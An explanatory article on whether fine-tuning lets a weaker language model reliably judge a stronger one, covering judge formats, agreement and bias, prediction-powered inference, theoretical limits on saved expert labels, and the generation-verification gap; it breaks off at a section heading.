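# Can fine-tuning let a weaker model judge a stronger one?

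## Judge models and the capability gap

In machine learning, a judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another language model, the evaluated model. Judges now do much of the grading that people used to do, because human grading is slow and expensive, and simple programs that compare wording work poorly on open-ended text. The judge is often less capable than the evaluated model. The capability gap is the difference between what the two models can do on the same tasks. Developers try to make up for it by fine-tuning the judge, which means training it further on examples of grading.

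A weaker model can struggle to judge an answer to a question it could not answer itself. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from subject experts and rejected any that the leading models of the time could answer. One of them, quoted in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. Suppose a frontier model replies with a number and a paragraph of anatomy, and someone asks a model small enough to run on a single graphics card whether the number is right. The small model could not have answered the question itself. It can check whether the reply is internally consistent, but that does not establish whether the number is right.

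If the prompt includes the expert's answer, the small model only has to check whether two numbers match, which it can probably do. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis grades the exam this way, using a language model to compare each answer with the known one and allowing a small tolerance for numbers, according to its *All evaluations* page. Most real uses of a weaker judge fall between these two situations.

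### What a judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, treat a judge as a function. In simplified notation:

(verdict, explanation, feedback) = J(type, criteria, item, reference)

The type determines whether the judge scores one item, compares two or ranks a list. The criteria define what counts as good, such as accuracy or clarity. The item is the text to grade, and the optional reference is a known correct answer. The verdict is the main output, but a judge may also return its reasons and suggestions for improvement.

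Most model judging uses one of three formats, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a prompt for each. One of the paper's test problems can illustrate all three. A customer buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, so the correct total is $280.

| Format | What the judge receives | What a good judge might return |
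|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | The problem and the answer "$295" | A short explanation, then "Rating: 2" out of 10 |
| Choosing between two answers | The problem and the answers "$115" and "$295" | "Tie", since both are wrong |
| Grading against a reference answer | The problem, the answer "$295" and the reference "$280" | "Incorrect" |

Scoring takes the least computation when there are many models to grade, but it can miss small differences between answers, and changing the judge can shift all the scores. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The two methods can also disagree. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. The order of the answers also matters.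 When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers and then swapped their positions, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

### Fine-tuning, and where grading examples come from

A pretrained model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples of one kind of work, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the desired output more likely. For a judge, each example pairs material to grade with the verdict it should receive. Prompting alone gives the judge instructions, and perhaps a few examples, without changing its parameters.

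In an early trial, Zheng and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was nearly useless as a judge when only prompted. It gave the same verdict in at most 16.2% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped, and between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs, depending on the prompt, ignored the required format. They then trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They also restricted its output to the first answer, the second, or a tie, which eliminated format errors. Consistency after a swap rose to 65%. Leaving out ties, the trained judge matched 85.5% of the votes in a separate test set, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, it matched 56.8%, well behind GPT-4's roughly 65%. The training and test votes came from the same website and covered many of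 the same chatbots, so the test was in-domain, meaning it used the same kind of tasks, answers and grading format as the training data.

People are the obvious source of the verdicts in the training examples. Zheng and colleagues collected a separate set of votes on their own questions by paying labellers, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 of them. A dollar a question is affordable for everyday chat, but questions about hummingbird anatomy or Palmyrene inscriptions need specialists, who are scarce.

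A stronger model can supply the verdicts instead. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) includes JudgeLM, a family of purpose-trained judges with 7 to 33 billion parameters, among the systems that rely on GPT-4 for scores. These labels are cheap and plentiful, but they carry the stronger model's mistakes, and the method no longer works when the evaluated model is the strongest there is.

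A program can label answers that have a checkable form, but not essays. It extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, as a number, an algebraic expression or a multiple-choice letter. Laddha and colleagues used such a program to decide which of their judges' verdicts were correct, and the same procedure can produce training examples. Individual steps of a solution can also be labelled automatically. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes Math-Shepherd, a model that grades each step of a mathematical argument and was developed without human annotation.

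### Three things a judge may lack

A wrong verdict can have quite different causes, and it is easy to lump them together as the judge being "too weak".

In the hummingbird case, the judge lacks subject knowledge. The relevant fact is in neither its parameters nor the prompt, so careful thought will not produce it. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), You, Cai and colleagues give a medical example in which checking a stated dose against current prescribing information requires a document the judge may never have received. They add that a judge without the information it needs falls back on its prior assumptions and may mark down a valid approach merely because it is unfamiliar.

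A judge can also lack the reasoning needed to check an answer, even when it has every relevant fact. The bookshop problem needs no special knowledge, yet when GPT-4 compared the answers $115 and $295, it judged $295 correct. Its explanation listed the right subtotals, $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 instead of $280. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to solve the problem alone, it got the right total. They also had it judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced that to 6, and showing it a reference solution it had written separately reduced it to 3. Twenty trials of an old model is a very small test, but it does show that a model that can solve a problem may still fail to check somebody else's solution. A weaker judge is worth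 considering because the reverse may also be possible, and a model may be able to check solutions to problems it cannot solve.

A judge also needs a grading standard that sets what to reward, what to forgive and how many marks to deduct for each fault. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive provision, Section 1023/1. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiners who gave 1 and 7 both noted the missing citation, as did the models, but they disagreed about how many marks to deduct for it. More legal knowledge would not have helped a judge decide which examiner to follow.

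Supplying the relevant knowledge and examining the remaining errors can help separate these causes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the authors graded a model's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. With these materials, they could grade reliably without specialist training, reaching a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A language-model judge matched the human verdict on 88.3% of answers. On 10.8% of answers, it rejected what people had accepted, and on only 0.9% it accepted what they had rejected. It typically marked down answers that were factually consistent but lacked detail, which looks much more like a stricter standard than ignorance of the law.

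Fine-tuning on examples of grading does not teach a judge the grading standard, subject knowledge, and the ability to check an argument equally well. The examples convey the standard directly, since each one shows how much a given fault lowers the grade. They teach subject knowledge only when they happen to include a fact the judge will need later. Whether they improve a model's ability to check an argument is much harder to predict.

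### Why anyone uses a weaker judge

Cost is the usual reason. Laddha and colleagues write the price of an evaluation as

C = N × (αB_in + βB)

where N is the number of answers to grade, B_in the length of the prompt, B the length of the judge's output, and α and β the prices per token (a token is a word or part of a word) of input and output. A smaller model lowers both prices, and a one-word verdict lowers B. Above about 10,000 judgments the bill becomes a real constraint, particularly when the judge serves as a reward model, meaning that its scores are used to train another model.

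Small judges can also perform well. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned for judging. The best, Phi-4, agreed with the answer-checking program on 89.55% of verdicts while limited to ten tokens of output, and one of the two models it graded had 32 billion parameters, more than twice its own size. However, every judge had the reference answer in its prompt, so the test did not measure grading without one. The evaluated models were also right most of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 95% and 82%, so a judge that always returned "correct" would have scored about 89% on that portion.

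Privacy is another motive, because grading through a commercial service sends the evaluated answers, and any confidential material in them, outside the organisation. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) suggests open models of 32 billion parameters or more, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, as alternatives, partly because users control where these models run.

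A saved copy of an open model also never changes, whereas a provider can alter a hosted model without notice, making this month's scores incomparable with last month's. Evaluators keep using old judges for the sake of consistency, even though a fixed judge falls a little further behind with each new model it grades. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, as the grader for its run of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. The firm's own test of office work always assigns a given pass-or-fail check to the same judge to keep scores comparable. The judges for those checks are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although the same test uses the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to compare submissions side by side.

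The remaining reason to use a weaker judge is that no stronger one exists when a developer finishes a model more capable than any other. The new model could grade itself, but it might favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, though they had too little data to establish a bias.

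### What MT-Bench established, and what it left open

Much of the confidence in language-model judges goes back to that same 2023 study. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, the MT-Bench set, and collected answers from six models. They compared GPT-4's preferences with about 3,000 votes from 58 people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that judges reach over 80% agreement with people. With ties included, the figures for the first part of each question fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better.

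GPT-4 was then the strongest model available, and the other five models in the study were weaker than it. The votes recorded which answer people preferred, which may not be the correct one when the question is hard and technical. The study therefore gave good support for using a strong model to judge everyday conversation, but only the small Vicuna trial tested a weaker model as a judge of stronger ones.

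Whether fine-tuning can let a weaker model judge a stronger one involves two questions. The narrow one is whether training can bring the weaker judge's verdicts close enough to the ground truth (the verdicts an expert, an answer key or a checking program would give) on a single task, such as marking one kind of exam under one fixed standard. The broad one is whether training can do this for everything the evaluated model can do, including work for which nobody has written grading examples. A yes to the narrow question does not imply a yes to the broad one, because a judge's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. In Laddha and colleagues' quick-verdict test, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained as a judge and was given reference answers, gave correct verdicts on 95.9% of mathematics answers but only 58.7% of answers to general reasoning questions.

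## How to measure whether the gap has closed

Whether a judge is close enough to the ground truth depends on what it is used for. The easiest standard to meet is agreement on single items, meaning how often the judge gives the same verdict as the expert or the answer key. Publishing a model's score also requires the judge's errors to cancel out on average. Choosing between models requires the judge to rank them correctly. A developer who uses a judge because expert labels are expensive needs to know how many of those labels it can replace, which is the hardest standard to meet.

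Evaluators usually report agreement, which is a poor guide to the other standards. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how the four standards relate and proved a limit on how many labels a judge can save when it makes at least as many errors as the model it grades.

### Agreement and bias

In their set-up every answer is right or wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. Three numbers then describe how a judge performs on a particular evaluated model:

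- b is the model's true score, the share of its answers that are right.
- p is the share of right answers that the judge accepts.
- q is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

The same numbers work for comparisons, where a "right" answer is one that experts preferred to a rival's, and for safety tests, where it is a safe one. Two measures follow from them:

agreement rate = bp + (1 − b)q

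judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The agreement rate is the fraction of all answers that the judge classifies correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Judge bias is the judge's average score minus the true average score, which equals the fraction of all answers that are wrong but accepted minus the fraction that are right but rejected. These two kinds of error therefore cancel each other in the bias, while errors of the same kind add up.

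A judge that agrees with the expert at a rate of r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. Take a model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and a judge that agrees with the expert on 90 of its answers. The model scores 90% if the judge's ten errors are all wrong answers that it accepted, and 70% if they are all right answers that it rejected. Two equally good models could therefore score 20 points apart, even though the judge agreed with the expert equally often on both. Dorner and colleagues conclude that if only r is known, a judge can reliably rank two models only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For models two points apart, which is typical at the frontier, agreement would have to exceed 99% on each of them.

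Real judges can come near this worst case. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* had an agreement rate of 88.3%, which limits its bias to just under 12 points in either direction. Its actual bias was about −10 points because almost all its errors were on the strict side.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes/no questions, the judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. It gets 80 right. Three models get 85, 90 and 95 right, each including the 80 the judge got right.

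| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers that the judge rejects | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 95 | 90 | 85 |

On yes/no questions that the judge gets wrong, it ranks models exactly backwards. Each question has only one wrong answer, so a model that is wrong gives the same answer as the judge and is marked correct, while a model that is right loses a mark. A judge that gets 80% of all the questions right would therefore give itself 100% and a perfect model 80%.

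The judge's agreement rate is 80% for all three models, but its bias is +10 points for Model A, zero for Model B and −10 for Model C. Someone who checked it only on Model B would find the score correct and might well trust its scores for the other two.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens with any judge and any set of models that fit the pattern. They assume that better models are right wherever the judge is right, and cite earlier research on classifiers that found this to be mostly true in practice. The effect weakens when there are more than two possible answers, because the model and the judge can choose different wrong answers, in which case the judge correctly rejects the model's. They tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, using the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate, to grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard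 in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

A judge can also make many more errors and still rank models correctly. If p and q are the same for every model, the score from the judge is

(1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

which rises steadily with b as long as p + q is more than 1. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. The scores themselves are still off. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge with fixed error rates overrates models below a certain true score and underrates those above it. When p and q are equal that point is 50%, so the judge underrates every good model. With both at 0.85, a model with a true score of 90% gets 78% and one at 95%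 gets 81.5%. The order survives, but the five-point gap shrinks to three and a half.

A judge can rank two models wrongly if its error rates differ between them, and they can differ a lot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points better, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and those of another, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. For Mistral Large, p + q − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 would mean that the verdicts carry no information. Gemma 4 31B is larger than both models it graded, so a judge can make this mistake even when it is the larger model.

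According to Dorner and colleagues, with enough data, a judge ranks models correctly if its bias on every model is smaller than half the smallest gap between any two models. Checking this requires measuring the bias separately for each model.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Judges tend to favour long or neatly formatted answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an evaluator cannot estimate this bias and subtract it using only the judge's own pairwise verdicts. If a model that writes longer answers keeps winning, quality and length explain the wins equally well. This held exactly in all 48 real pools of judges the paper examined, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. One of the paper's remedies is to add a small number of trusted reference points, ten or more, and use them to decide whether a correction is safe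 to apply.

The usual way to correct a judge with true labels is prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a large number of answers, N. An expert labels a small random sample of n further answers from the same model, and the judge grades those as well. The sample shows how far the judge's average is from the expert's, and the evaluator adds the difference back:

corrected score = judge's average on the N answers + average of (expert − judge) on the n answers

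Say the judge accepts 78% of 10,000 answers. The expert checks another 200 and accepts 181, while the judge accepts only 157 of the same 200. The judge accepted 24 too few, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected score is 90%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how flawed the judge is, because the sample measures the judge's errors on the model being evaluated.

The correction is also a noisy estimate, though, and with a mediocre judge it can be noisier than the expert's labels alone. Here, if the model's true score is 0.90 and the judge's p and q are both 0.85, each labelled answer contributes a variance of 0.136 to the correction, compared with 0.09 for the expert's label alone. An evaluator who used the plain correction would have got a more precise estimate by using only the expert's labels.

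The remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected score and the expert's average, with weight λ on the corrected score. A version called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. In this example, that λ is about 0.37. The result is never less precise than using the labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for accept/reject verdicts, PPI++ matches the best achievable precision in large samples.

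With the best λ and a practically unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the labels alone. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the ground truth across the model's answers. Variance falls in proportion to the number of labels, so adding the judge makes each label go further by

τ = 1/(1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues call τ the sample efficiency factor. A factor of 2 means that 500 expert labels and a judge give the same precision as 1,000 expert labels without one. Writing m for the average score the judge gives, the correlation is

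ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (m(1 − m))

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge cannot raise the factor above 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. Their 2025 conference version stated this result more broadly, but the January 2026 revision specifies that it applies to random samples, so it doesn't cover methods that adaptively choose which answers to label.

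τ makes it easy to find judges that meet every easier standard and still save nothing. A judge that ignores the answers and accepts 90% of them at random will give a 90% model exactly the right score and agree with the ground truth on 82% of that model's answers. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so the factor is 1. Correct rankings do not guarantee savings either. On yes/no questions, a judge that is right 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model, will eventually rank any set of models correctly, yet its factor on a 90% model is about 1.015. The judge in the reversal example has a factor of about 1.01 on each of its three models. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor can never exceed 1.125 in that situation.

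### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Their main theorem covers any judge whose agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. In that range ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. A developer who needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge will still need at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge produces.

The proof holds the agreement rate and the true score fixed and varies how the judge's errors divide between right and wrong answers. The correlation is greatest at one of the extremes. If the judge accepts every wrong answer, ρ² is at most one ninth. If it rejects every wrong answer, so that its only errors are rejected right answers, ρ² can be much higher. In this second case, the factor is 1.8 when the agreement rate and the true score are both 90%, and it approaches 2 only as both approach 100%.

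Most judges make both kinds of error, which reduces the savings. The table is for a judge that is equally likely to err on right and wrong answers, so p and q both equal its accuracy.

| Model's true score | Judge's accuracy | ρ² | Factor | Labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.35 | about 745 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 2.5 | about 395 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 | about 750 |

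A developer starts with a prompted judge that has an accuracy of 0.85 and replaces about a quarter of the labels. Fine-tuning raises its accuracy to 0.95, and it replaces about 60%. The developer then evaluates a new model that scores 0.98. The judge's accuracy hasn't changed, but it again replaces only about a quarter of the labels.

The drop occurs because more of the judge's rejections are mistakes when the model it judges is more accurate. Out of 1,000 answers from the 0.90 model, the trained judge rejects 95 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones, so about a third of its rejections are mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers from the 0.98 model, it rejects 19 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones, so nearly three quarters of its rejections are mistakes, and a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. To get the factor back to 2.5, the developer would have to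 train the judge to nearly 99% accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues also have a version of the theorem for judges that make fewer errors than the evaluated model. If the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. The trained judge above makes half as many errors as the 0.90 model, so its factor could be as high as 4, but it is only 2.5. Replacing nine tenths of the expert labels takes a factor of 10, so the judge can make at most one error for every five the model makes. That requires an accuracy of at least 98% on a model that scores 90%, and at least 99.6% on a model that scores 98%. To keep the gap closed by this standard, a fine-tuned judge has to improve along with the models it grades.

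### What MMLU and MT-Bench showed

Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor's upper limit for several pairs of judges and evaluated models, none newer than 2024. On MMLU, the limit was below 2, often well below, in every case except one, where the leading models of the time graded the far weaker Llama-2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded Llama-3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, the set of chat questions with human votes, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with the experts' majority vote. The factor came close to 2 for some of the six models and exceeded it for none.

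They then tested two ways around the limit. The first was to use the judge's probabilities, which give more information than a simple accept or reject. With the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the answers, the factor rose consistently. It went slightly over 2 for Llama-3 70B but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. The second was to look at subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. They split MMLU into its 57 subjects and had GPT-4 grade two stronger models, but the factor did not reach 2 in any subject.

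The consistency is impressive, but the MMLU experiments are weak evidence on whether a model can check answers that it could not have produced. The judge answered each question itself without seeing the evaluated model's answer, and the researchers checked whether the two answers matched, so its ability to judge depended on its ability to answer. The judge did read the answers on MT-Bench, but that experiment covered only one judge and six models from 2023. All the judges were general-purpose models, so neither benchmark tested what fine-tuning could add.

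### Whether the limit applies to a trained judge

The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate with the evaluated model's score, regardless of the judge's other abilities. A small model that would do badly on the questions could still, in principle, grade the answers with fewer errors than the evaluated model makes, and then the limit of 2 would not apply. Dorner and colleagues treat the agreement rate as a sign of the judge's capability only for tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. They exempt tasks where judging is substantially easier and tasks with abundant data for training a specialised evaluator. Experiments would have to show how often judging is easier, though small trained judges have done well on some tasks. The paper therefore does not rule out closing the gap by fine-tuning, provided the training produces a judge that errs less often than the model it grades.

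Training data may be expensive even when it is abundant. In the example above, raising the judge from 0.85 to 0.95 saved about 350 extra labels per evaluation of the 0.90 model. If the training took 5,000 expert labels, it would take about 15 such evaluations to save as many. On models that score 0.98, the trained judge saves only about 180 more labels per evaluation than the untrained one, so it would take about 28. The developer also needs fresh labels for the correction, because a judge will look more accurate than it is on answers that it saw in training. Training is much easier to justify when the grading examples already exist for some other reason, as they do for an exam board with years of marked scripts.

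### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge afresh on every new model. If an evaluator already knew p and q, there would be no need to spend labels on measuring them. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, would recover the true score directly:

b = (judge's score + q − 1)/(p + q − 1)

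With p and q of 0.85 and a raw score of 0.78, this gives 0.90.

Known error rates would also remove the ceiling on savings. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) that the savings factor would then be 1 + (N/n)ρ², which keeps growing as the judge grades more answers. If the judge's accuracy is 0.85 and the model's is 0.90, with 50 judge verdicts for every expert label, the factor would be nearly 14, compared with 1.35 when the evaluator has to learn the error rates from the labels.

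They call this case idealised, since nobody knows a judge's exact error rates in advance, and small mistakes in those rates greatly distort the estimate when the model is strong. Suppose a judge rejects 4% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, but the evaluator thinks it rejects 5% of right answers. For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the formula will give an error rate of 0.9%. Using error rates measured on another model's answers can be even worse. When Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models in the biology comparison, the corrected results put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind, further from the truth than the raw verdicts. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8.

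Shen and colleagues propose a compromise that assumes only that the judge's error rates lie within certain bounds. Their method finds the true score, and the error rates within those bounds, that together best fit all the labels and verdicts. The bounds on each error rate form a 75% credible interval calculated from the expert-labelled answers, which is a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true rate given those labels. The interval narrows as more labels come in. The method has a small bias in exchange for lower variance. Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it, because that theorem covers only unbiased methods.

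The gains are modest. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by up to about 9% compared with existing methods that combined labels and verdicts. A variant that groups the answers by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The largest improvements came when labels were scarce. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

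The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers are random samples from the same evaluated model, that every verdict is yes or no, and that the bounds are roughly right. If the bounds are too tight and exclude the true error rates, collecting more data will not remove the bias, and with enough labels the method without bounds will do better. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they use the same labels to set the bounds and estimate the score, which their theory does not cover.

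Their main tests also used judges much larger than the evaluated models: an 8-billion-parameter judge for a model with half a billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter judge for one with 7 billion. These tests are therefore weak evidence about a judge less capable than the model it grades. Shen and colleagues suggest that future work could transfer information about a judge's reliability from tasks with many labels to tasks with few. A developer might hope to do the same from older models to a new one, but that would work only if the judge erred about as often on the new model's answers as on the older models' answers.

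## Is judging easier than answering?

The factor-of-two limit does not apply to a judge that makes fewer errors than the model it grades. A weaker model can only be such a judge on tasks where judging is easier than answering. The usual argument for expecting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking an answer takes less ability than producing it.
2. A smaller model can learn a simpler function.
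3. So a small model, trained to judge, can grade the answers of a larger one.

Even if checking is easier than answering, it has to be easier by enough to make up for the capability gap between the two models. A model that is slightly better at checking than at answering may still be a poor judge of a much stronger model.

### Where checking is cheap

To solve a four-by-four sudoku, a player has to fill the empty cells so that every row, column and two-by-two block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a finished grid only requires looking at those twelve groups and confirming that the original clues are still there. The difference widens on larger grids, because checking time grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the time known solving methods may need grows exponentially.

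Code is also easier to judge than to write when tests exist. Writing a program that finds the shortest route through a road network takes skill, but someone with almost none can run it on fifty networks with known shortest routes. They don't need to understand the program, though the tests can miss a bug.

A factual question with no source to consult, like the one about the hummingbird, is different. A judge that doesn't know the answer may still be able to reject some wrong ones. For example, someone who doesn't know the year of a treaty may know that it came after a particular war, and so can rule out earlier dates. But this partial knowledge doesn't help the judge recognise a good answer.

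Proofs are somewhere in between. The proof supplies the main idea, so the checker doesn't have to find it. But if a step reads "it clearly follows that", the checker has to work out whether it does follow, which can mean solving part of the problem again.

### Measuring the difference

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it by letting a judge filter a set of answers:

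gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 40 times. The judge keeps 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 60% of what it keeps is right, and the gap is 20 points. Using the same b, p and q as in the formula for the agreement rate, and m for the share of all answers the judge keeps, the formula for a single question is

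gap = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)/m

The gap is positive whenever p + q is more than 1, which is easy to achieve. In this example, a judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones would still have a gap of about three points, though few people would rely on it.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from open models of the time, none of them trained as judges. On two sets of mathematics problems, medium and large models got better results by scoring their own answers and filtering out the low-scoring ones, provided they wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Nearly every method of checking failed to help the smallest models, including the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.

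On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than one percentage point. This fits the idea that recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

The results on four-by-four sudokus are more surprising. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering raised its accuracy to about 26%. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Checking a solution means checking twelve groups of four numbers, which is trivial for a computer program but was apparently too hard for the smaller model. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but very little sudoku. If they are right, the smaller model lacked practice, and fine-tuning might well supply it. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the smaller model may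 instead be unable to follow a twelve-step procedure reliably.

Song and colleagues also had models filter each other's answers, which comes closest to having a weak model judge a strong one. The gap grew with the judge's pretraining compute and shrank with the pretraining compute of the model that wrote the answers. Part of the shrinkage is arithmetic, because filtering can add at most one percentage point when a model is already right 99% of the time. They also think a stronger model's errors are harder to detect, and they warn that a smaller model checking a larger one will not always produce a positive gap.

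### Recognising a flaw and naming it

Judging involves more than one ability. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to answer questions, detect whether an answer contained a flaw, and write a critique naming the flaw. They trained the same model on all three tasks, so differences in performance between the tasks could not come from differences in knowledge between models.

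Their main task was summarising one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They added four artificial tasks in which a program could check both the answers and the critiques. One was adding two six-digit numbers. If the model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Another was finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. There, a critique only has to point to one clause the answer doesn't satisfy.

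Larger models were generally better at critiquing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to critique. This is encouraging for self-checking, but much less so for a small judge, which must critique the harder answers without the larger model's ability.

Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' ability to critique answers catching up with their ability to recognise flawed ones. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. A judge's verdict can therefore be right when its explanation is poor, so explanations are an unreliable measure of how good a judge is. Comparing its verdicts with the ground truth is the better test.

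### Does a simpler function need a smaller model?

The best argument that judging is easier to learn than answering comes from a puzzle about how developers train chatbots. Many first train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. They then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces answers and training makes the ones the reward model scores highly more likely. This usually works better than training the chatbot on the pairs directly, even though all the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from those pairs, so it can lose information but not add any.

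Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods should produce the same chatbot under idealised conditions, most importantly that the reward model and the chatbot can represent equivalent sets of functions. They examined several explanations for why this doesn't hold in practice and favoured one based on the generation-verification gap. On many tasks, the rule that separates good answers from bad ones is simpler than the rule for writing good answers, so it is easier to learn from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among chatbots that would be optimal under some simple scoring rule, a much smaller set than all possible chatbots.

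This supports training judges, but it doesn't establish that the judges can be small. Swamy and colleagues argue that the simpler rule is easier to learn even when the reward model and the chatbot come from the same class of functions, and note that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the chatbots they score. Their argument is mainly about how much a model can learn from a given set of examples, not how many parameters it needs.

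How small a judge can be depends on what it has to represent. The rule for checking a sudoku is short and the same for every puzzle. But checking trivia answers requires about as many facts as answering the questions, and a small model has less room for them. Even a short rule can depend on abilities that a small model doesn't have. For example, applying the rule "reject the proof if any step fails" requires understanding every step.

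### JudgeBench and hard pairs of answers

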